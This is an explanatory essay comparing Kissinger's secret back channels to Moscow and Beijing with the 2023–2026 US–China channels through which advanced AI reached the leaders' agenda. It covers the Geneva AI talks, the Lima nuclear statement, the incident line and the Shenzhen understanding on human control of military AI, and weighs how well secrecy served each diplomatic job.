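# Can secret back channels work for US–China diplomacy on AI?

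## What a secret back channel is and how Kissinger's worked

A back channel is a hidden line of communication between two leaders, which a few envoys run without the knowledge of most of the leaders' own officials. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, ran two around 1970, one to Moscow and one to Beijing, and each led to an announcement that surprised most of his own government. The question in December 2026 is whether the same method could help the United States and China agree on advanced AI. President Donald Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026. In September they set up official talks on AI, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence" (SI), and agreed on a line for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that in November, in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans must always take part in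 military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that promise. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leaders who already make unwritten promises about AI may well want a more private way to negotiate them, and Kissinger's two lines are the best-documented attempt to create one.

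### Kinds of channel

In a back channel, an envoy speaks for the leader, so the other side can treat his words as an offer, and most of the leader's own government does not know that the talks exist. *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) explains that the name plays on "front channel", American diplomats' term for the regular traffic between embassies and foreign ministries. William Burr edits declassified records at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

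An official dialogue is a publicly announced meeting of government delegations, though what the delegates say may stay confidential. The US and China agreed to talks of this kind in September 2026, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's promise that they would convene by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which used nearly identical sentences but different names for the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

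Track Two means private meetings of scholars, former officials and company staff who do not speak for their governments. Officials sometimes use these meetings to prepare for formal negotiations. Sarah Beran, who handled China on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, recalls in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that military talks broke off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran's team floated ideas for restarting them in Track Two meetings and took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. Used this way, Track Two resembles a back channel, but its participants cannot make promises on a president's behalf.

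An incident line is a standing, publicly known contact through which one government warns the other of a serious event. It works only if the other side answers. During the 2023 spy balloon episode, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line between the two militaries, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, as Kimmel recounts in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

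At a summit, the leaders meet in person and in public view, usually to confirm what others have prepared. Some arrangements fall between these types. In the strategic channel of 2023 and 2024, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi spoke for their leaders in private, but the press knew of the meetings.

### The line to Moscow

In February 1969, weeks after taking office, Nixon arranged for the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to meet Kissinger privately and without the knowledge of the State Department, which Nixon despised. They first met alone on 21 February, and only Dobrynin wrote a record of the meeting. They discussed Berlin, Vietnam, the Middle East and arms control, and Kissinger assured Dobrynin that Nixon did not intend to intervene in Eastern Europe. For almost two years the channel produced more talk than agreement. In December 1970 Dobrynin told Kissinger that he and the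 Soviet leadership thought their many conversations were getting nowhere, and Kissinger, by Dobrynin's account, became "noticeably agitated".

Meanwhile the official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969, had stalled. Soviet leaders wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile systems (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Nixon insisted on limiting offensive weapons in the same deal, because the Soviet Union was quickly adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) while the United States had more or less frozen its own numbers.

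On 9 January 1971 Kissinger took an offer to the Soviet embassy. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study of Nixon's secret White House tapes, Washington would accept an ABM agreement if Moscow kept working on offensive limits and started no new ICBMs until the two sides had settled those limits. Nixon and the Soviet leaders would agree on this framework in an exchange of letters, and the official delegations would then work out the details. Kissinger also raised Berlin at the meeting. In a passage reproduced in the State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, an aide, William Hyland, later described Kissinger's plan to bring the Berlin and SALT talks into his private channel while signalling to China that Washington was ready to move. Kissinger also told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that 1971 was the year that counted because the election would take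 up 1972.

Dobrynin brought back an encouraging reply on 23 January and the Politburo's agreement in principle in early February. Firm acceptance took until late April, which he said was partly because a Communist Party congress was occupying the leadership.

On the American side, only Nixon, Kissinger and a handful of White House staff knew about the talks. Secretary of State William Rogers, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and the chief SALT negotiator, Gerard Smith, did not. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, could consult Foreign Ministry experts who knew about the talks, whereas Kissinger consulted nobody at the State Department. In a cable of 14 February 1971, Dobrynin noted that this made Kissinger nervous about detail. The worst result, described by Burr, was that Kissinger at first agreed to leave submarine-launched missiles out of the freeze, which "caused great complications later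 on".

In May the secret talks caused confusion in the official ones. Vladimir Semyonov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, began describing to Smith a deal close to the one Kissinger had offered Dobrynin, first at a dinner on 4 May and then for five hours on a boat trip. Smith did not know about Kissinger's offer and thought this was a new Soviet proposal. On 11 May Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin in some distress, according to the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He now had to help draft an official American answer to Semyonov, and he could not tell his colleagues what the proposal was because, he said, "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semyonov had no authority to propose anything. The State Department historians who edited the wider SALT record describe the exchanges between Smith and Kissinger as "a dialogue of miscommunication, if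 not outright misunderstanding".

The envoys then settled the text. Kissinger wanted wording that would make the ABM deal and the missile freeze simultaneous. Dobrynin replied that the Soviet letter already implied this and that going back to Moscow would take another two weeks, and Kissinger accepted an oral assurance instead. Nixon (1971) read the joint statement on television on 20 May. In it, the two governments promised to concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with concluding" it, to agree on "certain measures" about offensive weapons.

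Smith had learned of all this over breakfast the day before. His note of the conversation, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, gives an unusually good view of a back channel from the outside. He told Kissinger that the drafting was loose and that critics would attack a promise to agree later. Kissinger replied that he had no room for further changes. Smith congratulated him on keeping the secret, and added afterwards that he could take no responsibility for the wording. Rogers took the news badly when Nixon told him the same morning. According to the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, Rogers asked why nobody had informed him but did not demand a part in the talks. Nixon had prepared for this in February by vaguely mentioning to Rogers "writing a letter or something", and he later cited that remark as proof of consultation.

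So the public learned the result but not how it was reached. Kissinger could not mention Dobrynin to reporters, and some of them credited Smith and Semyonov with the breakthrough, which infuriated Nixon. Historians could compare Kissinger's and Dobrynin's accounts only much later, especially after the American and Russian governments jointly published their records in 2007.

The vague wording delayed the agreements by a year. When the delegations met again, the Soviet side wanted to finish the ABM agreement before turning to the freeze, while the Americans wanted to negotiate both in parallel. They also disagreed about whether the freeze covered submarines. Resolving these disputes took another secret trip by Kissinger, to Moscow in April 1972, and further bargaining at the summit that May, where Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement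 on offensive missiles.

Keeping secrets from Secretary of State Rogers also had a political drawback, because it drew a foreign ambassador into an American quarrel. In February 1972 Kissinger met Dobrynin to tell him which subjects Rogers did and did not know about, so that Dobrynin would not give anything away. Dobrynin reported home that the situation was "unique". Earlier, Kissinger had hinted that Soviet leaders should not receive Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic rival to Nixon. Dobrynin instead advised Moscow that such visits could be a useful means of pressure.

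In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits the back channel with the SALT framework, the Berlin agreement of September 1971 and the Moscow summit. He and Nixon maintained that the normal bureaucratic process could never have delivered the arms agreements. Smith and other advocates of arms control thought that secrecy caused more trouble than it saved, and they blamed it for the failure to limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs). The tapes do not settle the matter, as Garrity and Mahan acknowledge. Semyonov's boat trip is the most interesting evidence, but it could support either view. If he was speaking for himself, the official talks were already close to Kissinger's bargain. If he was repeating what he had heard in Moscow, the back channel had moved the Soviet position. In that one telephone call, Dobrynin claimed both that the Soviet delegation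 knew nothing of the private talks and that Semyonov had orders not to discuss them. The second claim seems likelier, since the head of the Soviet delegation had already let slip to his American counterpart in 1970 that the leaders were secretly discussing a summit.

### The line to Beijing

Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, so this channel needed go-betweens. From 1969 the White House sent signals through Paris, Warsaw, Romania and Pakistan, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Getting to Beijing* (2011). In December 1969 Kissinger discussed Pakistan's role as intermediary with its ambassador, Agha Hilaly, a conversation recorded in the first document of the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. These efforts achieved little at first, and the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 set them back. In September 1970 Nixon told Kissinger to try again. Kissinger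 used several routes at once, including the Romanian government and Jean Sainteny, an old friend with contacts at the Chinese embassy in Paris.

The Pakistani route succeeded, and Burr (2002) traces its messages almost day by day. Nixon met Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, on 25 October 1970. In December Hilaly, the Pakistani ambassador, delivered a message from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. The White House gave Hilaly its answer on 16 December, and it reached Beijing on 5 January 1971. Zhou did not reply for more than three months. In April China invited American table tennis players to visit, and Nixon said publicly that he wanted to go to China. On 27 April Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when Hilaly arrived with Zhou's reply. Nixon wrote back on 10 May. Zhou's next message, dated 29 May, welcomed Kissinger to China for "a preliminary secret meeting" to arrange a presidential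 visit (quoted in Nixon Foundation, 2014).

On 20 May, the day of the SALT announcement, Kissinger sent Beijing a message about it through the US ambassador in Pakistan, because he and Nixon wanted to assure the Chinese that the arms talks were not aimed at them.

Kissinger left Washington on 1 July on what looked like an ordinary Asian tour, with stops in Saigon, Bangkok and New Delhi. His cover story was that he would fall ill in Pakistan and rest at a hill station for a few days. A member of his party recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that Kissinger really did fall ill in India, and had to hide it because he was supposed to get sick in Pakistan. After a public banquet in Islamabad, the travellers drove to the airport at about three in the morning and flew to Beijing. Kissinger and Zhou talked for nearly seven hours on 9 July and again over the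 next two days.

Kissinger made concessions on Taiwan to secure Nixon's visit to China. At the first session he said that Washington was not advocating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", promised to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces on the island once the Vietnam War ended, and said he expected the two countries to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term. Zhou then called the prospect of diplomatic relations "hopeful" for the first time. In return Nixon got his invitation and a new way to put pressure on Moscow. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Taiwan came up "only briefly" in that session, but by Burr's count it takes up about nine of the transcript's 46 pages. China's archives remain largely closed, so the available record of the exchange is the American one.

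Rogers and the rest of the government did not know that Nixon and Kissinger were courting Beijing in the spring of 1971. The world found out on 15 July, when Nixon announced his coming trip. Nixon and Kissinger meant the secrecy to be temporary, since their goal was a public visit.

Kissinger's back channel caused several problems. Nixon and Kissinger gave Japan no advance notice, despite an earlier understanding that the two countries would coordinate on China, and the shock helped to sour relations for years, according to the National Security Archive. When Pakistan's army brutally repressed the population of East Pakistan in 1971 and war with India followed, Nixon leaned towards Pakistan, partly because it had acted as go-between with China. Kissinger also could not keep to the timetable on Taiwan that he had privately promised Zhou. Nixon resigned in 1974, and his successor, Gerald Ford,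 could not break with Taipei without enraging the right wing of the Republican Party. Kissinger's promise had depended on Nixon's political strength, and Zhou had no way to hold Ford to it.

### What made the two lines work

Each envoy could make commitments for his leader. Kissinger saw Nixon almost every weekday, and Dobrynin carried texts that the Politburo had approved. While the two men were polishing the May 1971 statement, Dobrynin remarked that in nine years he had never before seen his whole government work on each sentence. Semyonov lacked such authority, so when he talked at length about roughly the right bargain, nobody could tell whether he was offering it.

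Kissinger's back channels also dealt with things that governments controlled. A leader could order his own side to stop building missiles and radars, or to withdraw troops from Taiwan, without any company's consent. Nixon's control still had limits, because his bargaining power depended on the American ABM programme and he had to plead with senators of both parties not to cut it while he negotiated.

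Each side could also count the other's silos and launchers with satellites and other sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means. Both 1972 agreements named these as the way to verify compliance and forbade either side to interfere with them. Kissinger and Dobrynin therefore did not need to trust each other's numbers. Nixon's foreign policy report, excerpted in the University of Groningen's *SALT Issues for the Future*, called adequate verification "essential to both sides" and admitted special difficulty with MIRVs. A satellite could find a missile but could not count the warheads under its nose cone. Neither agreement limited MIRVs, though Nixon and Kissinger had also rejected a ban for other reasons.

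Because few people knew about the channel, the envoys could drop a position without a fight in the press or between departments. But information still leaked. In 1971 a newspaper published an American SALT position, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were receiving papers copied from Kissinger's files.

Washington and Beijing also had a common enemy, the Soviet Union. In 1969 Mao Zedong asked four marshals to assess world politics. Two of them, Chen Yi and Ye Jianying, feared a clash with the Soviets and proposed playing "the card of the United States" against them. Two years later Ye met Kissinger in Beijing. Shi's *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?* cites analysts who believe that back channels lose their value when the two countries no longer share a rival. That is plausible for a realignment like the one in 1971, but not every back channel needs a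 common rival, since Moscow and Washington were each other's main enemy and still made deals through Dobrynin.

The Diplomat's *Should the US Initiate a New Round of Backroom Diplomacy With China?* proposes a different test, which requires a president who badly wants better relations, strong opposition at home, and some sign that Beijing is receptive. All three conditions held for Nixon, and Zhou signaled Beijing's interest early by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into Chinese waters. Opposition at home explains why a president would hide the talks, since without it ordinary diplomatic channels would be enough.

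### The four jobs

Kissinger's back channels did four distinct jobs, and a back channel works to the extent that it does at least one of them better than open diplomacy would.

A back channel can show each side the other's limits. Zhou learned in one afternoon how far Nixon would go on Taiwan. But each side can also misread the other. On 5 May 1972 Dobrynin concluded from a talk with Kissinger that Nixon's wish for a successful summit was restraining him in Vietnam, but three days later Nixon announced a major escalation there.

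Envoys can also trade concessions that neither government could risk offering in public. The exchange of an ABM treaty for a missile freeze is the clearest example. It was also the most demanding, because each side had to be able to keep its promises and verify that the other had done the same.

A back channel can prepare a leaders' announcement, as it did for the SALT statement of 20 May 1971 and the 15 July announcement that Nixon would visit China. The secrecy has to last only weeks or months, and the envoys need only produce a text that both leaders will read out. The SALT statement shows how little agreement such a text may contain.

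The remaining job of a back channel is to pass warnings and reassurance in a crisis. State Department historians credit the Dobrynin line with helping the United States and the Soviet Union avoid conflict and manage crises abroad. In September 1970 Kissinger used it to object to a Soviet submarine base under construction in Cuba. According to his record, he told Dobrynin that relations had reached a "turning point". Dobrynin's reports were usually fuller, but his report of this conversation doesn't include the phrase, and Burr suspects that Kissinger may have added tough language to please Nixon. In April 1972, when North Vietnamese troops were attacking with Soviet weapons, Kissinger told Dobrynin that any American response would not be deliberately directed against Soviet interests. American bombing followed, but Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow the next month.

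## How AI has passed through US–China channels, 2023 to 2026

Kissinger's trip to Beijing set a precedent. Under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama, the national security adviser often had a direct line to a senior Chinese official and used it to prepare the leaders' meetings. The line lapsed in Trump's first term, when national security advisers changed often. Joe Biden's adviser, Jake Sullivan, reopened it in 2023 with Wang Yi, the Communist Party's top foreign policy official. It became known as the strategic channel, and AI reached Biden and Xi Jinping's agenda through it.

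### The strategic channel

Biden and Xi agreed to set up the channel when they met in Bali in November 2022. Three months later a Chinese spy balloon drifted across the United States, an American fighter shot it down, and Beijing suspended contacts. The two sides kept their efforts to repair the damage more secret than anything the channel did later. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, recounts that Beijing sent a former ambassador, Cui Tiankai, on a fact-finding trip to Washington and New York, and that the White House used him as a back channel. More talks followed at the Chinese embassy in Washington, and in Beijing between the US ambassador, Nicholas Burns, and the then foreign minister, Qin Gang. Only a very small circle in the administration knew about them.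 Over several months the two sides settled which subjects the channel would cover, how to hide the meetings, and what each government would announce afterwards.

Sullivan spoke for Biden because a national security adviser can travel with less notice than a secretary of state. He first met Wang in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China* (Sevastopulo, Financial Times, 2024) reconstructs the meeting from interviews with officials of both countries. The two sides chose Vienna because it was halfway between their capitals and a meeting there would attract little attention. The delegations rarely left their hotel, and the opening dinner had only four people on each side so that Sullivan and Wang could talk instead of reading prepared points. Sevastopulo reports more than eight hours of talks over two days, while a former official told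 Chivvis and Hsia that they lasted more than fifteen.

Later meetings usually had three sessions, one on US–China relations, one on world affairs and one on Taiwan. For the Taiwan session, the American side shrank to Sullivan and one or two others. Before each meeting, the White House agreed with the departments which messages should go to Wang and which through other officials.

That consultation is the main difference from Kissinger's practice. A photograph from Vienna shows Daniel Kritenbrink, an assistant secretary of state, among Sullivan's companions, whereas Nixon's secretary of state learned of the SALT deal on the eve of its announcement. On the Chinese side, Wang became foreign minister again in the summer of 2023. Sullivan and Wang hid their meetings from the press and other governments, but only briefly. A senior American official briefed reporters on the Vienna talks within about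 a day (End, 2023). The White House disclosed the next meeting, in Malta in September, as soon as it was over, according to Today in the Markets' *US and China officials meet in Malta ahead of possible Biden-Xi summit*. The press reported the January 2024 meeting in Bangkok before it took place, as GZERO Media's *US and China set up back-channel meetings as pressure over Yemen grows* shows. Thailand's foreign ministry also commented on those talks, which The Jakarta Post's *The intense diplomacy to stop a US-China war* (2024) describes as two sessions of six hours each. In August 2024 Sullivan travelled openly to China, and the White House published its *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) on the day the talks ended. Chivvis and Hsia count five meetings, including one in Washington in October 2023, which Sevastopulo leaves out for a total of four.

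AI was a minor subject in these talks. The two envoys spent most of their time on Taiwan, Russia's war in Ukraine and the rivalry over technology. In Malta they discussed what Biden and Xi might announce if Xi came to California that November, including a dialogue on AI, restored military contacts and Chinese action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In Bangkok they prepared for the AI dialogue.

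Meanwhile the United States was restricting China's access to the chips AI depends on. It had introduced export controls in October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023, ten days before Wang came to Washington to finish preparing the summit. Wang repeatedly told Sullivan that China opposed the controls. In Bangkok he insisted they were meant to contain China's economic rise, and Sullivan could not persuade him that they were about national security.

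### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and talked for over four hours. They agreed to begin government talks on the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and Wang appeared serious about setting up something like a red telephone for AI emergencies. The two governments announced an incident line in September 2026, almost three years after the idea came up.

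The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments announced them in advance and kept the discussion private. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. The choice of Chhabra may not have helped. The export controls were the policy the Chinese most resented, and Chivvis and Hsia describe him as a key player on them.

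Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and abruptly lost them. The Americans wanted to discuss the danger that people might lose control of advanced systems. The Chinese treated this as an academic, almost theoretical worry and quickly moved on to export controls. *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relayed a warmer account from China's state radio, which described the exchange as thorough, professional and constructive and said it covered technological risks and global governance. But the broadcaster also reported that Beijing had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, so the two accounts agree on what divided the delegations.

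Sullivan's explanation for the failure is that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do any intellectual task a person can, and so found talk of losing control rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so ignorant of its risks. He thinks China had fallen behind rather than chosen a different course.

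The preparation was also thin. Sullivan and Wang seem to have given the Geneva delegations only a topic, whereas in 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin gave the official SALT delegations a bargain to work out in detail. The two sides in Geneva understood the topic differently and had not agreed beforehand how chips would fit in. The American presidential election was six months away, which gave the Chinese little reason to make an early concession, and no second round followed.

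Yet on 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chivvis and Hsia call this the first time China agreed to shared language on AI and on bilateral nuclear arms control. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal". It was more surprising because China had suspended the nuclear arms talks in July, in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan, and Biden had only two months left in office.

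At Lima, the leaders spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but later accounts have overstated their promise. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also cover the computers that sort warnings from radar and satellites or suggest responses to a commander. Either military could give AI a large part in everything that comes before the decision and still keep the promise. Neither side had to disclose anything or had a way to check whether the other was complying.

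Advocates of Track Two say that unofficial meetings prepared the way for this sentence. Scholars and former officials from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been discussing AI and national security since 2019, so the idea was familiar in both capitals before the leaders took it up. This is plausible because Beran's team had used Track Two in this way to restart the military talks. But it doesn't show that the leaders took the idea from those meetings. The officials Chivvis and Hsia interviewed remembered the Lima statement as something the American government wanted and worked to secure from the Chinese government.

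### From a two-year silence to Shenzhen

The strategic channel ended with Biden's presidency. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. Contact between the two countries' leaders was also fragile. *Don't Blink*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how Trump and Xi spoke in November 2024 and January 2025, but then avoided even lower-level trade talks after the April 2025 tariff increases because neither wanted to give way first. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a two-year halt in official talks on AI safety.

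In April 2026 Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic, changed the mood in Washington. Anthropic had withheld it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer systems on a large scale. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. On 10 May, days before Trump left for Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI but had not decided how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said at the time that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers. Nixon had hidden his approach to Beijing from opponents like these, but Trump's officials told the press about the discussions before those discussions had produced anything.

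The leaders met in Beijing that week. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch talks between the governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua, advised discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

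Little happened over the summer. In July Chris Slevin visited Beijing with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body. Mint's *US and China agree AI needs guardrails. Their ideas are very different* reports that Chinese officials asked his delegation many questions and were eager to know where the talks stood and whether they might loosen American limits on high-tech sales. In August Wang Huning, the party's leading ideologue, received American business people and researchers in Beijing and appeared to agree that the two countries should discuss guardrails for AI. People familiar with the meeting soon described it to the press.

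A hidden channel could have been running at the same time. The Chinese officials' questions to visitors are only slight evidence against one, since Kissinger's own colleagues would have sounded just as ignorant in early 1971. The events of September are better evidence, because the agreement came from negotiators whose meetings were publicly known.

By then the subject had become urgent, but the American government remained divided. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that some of Trump's officials doubted the value of negotiating with China because they did not believe an agreement could be verified or enforced. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and that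 the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). He wanted them to agree first on which dangers mattered most, and mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who work for no government. China's official news agency published its own account, and China Daily put AI in its headline, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

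Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's statement to reporters on 24 September that this had been the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. AI was now part of regular negotiations, but it shared an agenda with tariffs. Thorbecke had argued on 10 September that the AI talks should be protected from the economic contest so that neither side could use catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. The Chinese had already steered the Geneva talks towards trade restrictions, and the Americans' choice of a trade negotiation as the venue in New York makes it harder to resist linking the two issues.

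Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at the end of it the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident line. Chris McGuire, who worked on the export controls in Biden's White House, thought these modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders, and the next day Bessent told CNBC about their understanding on military decisions. At a press conference, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi wanted moderate regulation for safety, but that he would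 not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the White House had not responded to a request for comment on the agreement.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session promised for November. Frudd and other reporters described the presidents' conversation but mentioned neither a meeting of AI delegations nor the exchange on testing methods. The session may have taken place without publicity, but both governments had announced it in advance and had an obvious interest in announcing a result.

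### The American and Chinese wording

The two governments have published their own accounts of every agreement on AI. The table sets the wording side by side.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Where the wording appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Chivvis and Hsia |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The leaders "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" | TAG24 |
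| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel to help calm serious incidents | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" | The White House and China's state news agency |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | The two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" | Bessent, on CNBC, and China's state news agency |

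The American and Chinese accounts from September are the closest of the three pairs from 2026. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) summarises the White House announcement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. Both governments promised another meeting, by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. Some newspapers took this to be the dialogue's first session, but Xinhua called it "the next round", which fits Beijing's view that the New York talks had been the first. The White House did not say when the incident line would open, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to disclose.

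The governments disagreed more about the name. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump posted that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but it kept using its own. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referring on 28 September to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and calling for the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology, a point missing from the American account. The difference over the name harmed neither side. But Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of what Xi had said, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders agreed on the term.

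In Shenzhen the difference was more serious. Bessent described the understanding in three ways in a single interview. He first said that humans would take part in any military decision made by AI, then that AI would not act on its own in "major military actions". Finally, he said that nobody would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. A ship's defences that shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break the first version and comply with the last. Xi's words, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, do not mention the military. "Human control" of AI could equally mean officers approving a strike or a government keeping tight control of chatbots.

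The leaders could put a promise in writing when they wanted to. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence was decades old and all three countries had endorsed it before, so it was easy to repeat. The promise about military AI was new and concerned programmes already under way. Frudd notes that on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone forces. Two Senate bills to preserve human judgement in the use of such weapons had not passed.

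### The record against the four jobs

Sullivan and Wang were most effective at showing each other their limits. Wang presented Taiwan as a line that Washington must not cross, and Sullivan explained what the United States was doing and why, sometimes before it acted. Chivvis and Hsia credit the channel with Beijing's fairly mild response to new technology restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Their evidence comes mostly from Biden officials, and they suspect some of those officials of exaggerating the channel's effect on Taiwan. They also link the channel to China's calm about nuclear cooperation between the United States and South Korea in April 2023, but Sullivan and Wang did not meet until May.

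On AI, the envoys learned that China would not accept the chip controls and that Washington would not drop them. This was useful to know, but both governments were already saying it in public. In September 2026 the Trump administration learned more from a published article in which China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning matched private thinking in Xi's government.

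Secrecy should help most with trading concessions, and the strategic channel did arrange one such deal. In June 2020 the United States had sanctioned a forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security over its role in repression in Xinjiang. Sullivan's team offered to lift the sanctions quietly if China acted against the makers of fentanyl ingredients. The Americans thought their counterparts needed something to show their superiors, and the analysts the White House consulted judged that the sanctions had only symbolic effect. The leaders confirmed the deal at Woodside. China warned its companies against trading in the chemicals, and the flow fell noticeably.

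Nobody has made a comparable trade over AI. The obvious American concession would be looser limits on advanced chips, but in 2023 and 2024 Washington refused to discuss them as part of a trade. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including for Chinese users who rent computing power abroad. Bessent also said that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best chip Nvidia could sell it under licence, because it wanted to build its own. If he is right, offering that chip would gain Washington less than it would have in 2023, though more powerful ones might still tempt Beijing. The Lima and Shenzhen promises required no concession from either side that the other could see.

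The channels have helped AI diplomacy most by preparing announcements. The Malta talks led to the AI talks promised at Woodside, and the New York talks led to the dialogue and incident line announced five days later. The Christian Science Monitor's *In China, Jake Sullivan cements a triumph of quiet diplomacy* traces about 20 lines of communication, including the talks on AI safeguards, to Sullivan's contacts with Chinese officials. But Sullivan and Wang met in secret before Woodside, Bessent and He met in full view of the press, and both pairs produced a promise to talk, so it's hard to argue that the AI part of the Woodside package needed secrecy. There is a better case that the fentanyl deal did, because Biden would otherwise have had to defend lifting sanctions imposed over Xinjiang before the deal was made, when Republicans were already attacking him for talking to Beijing.

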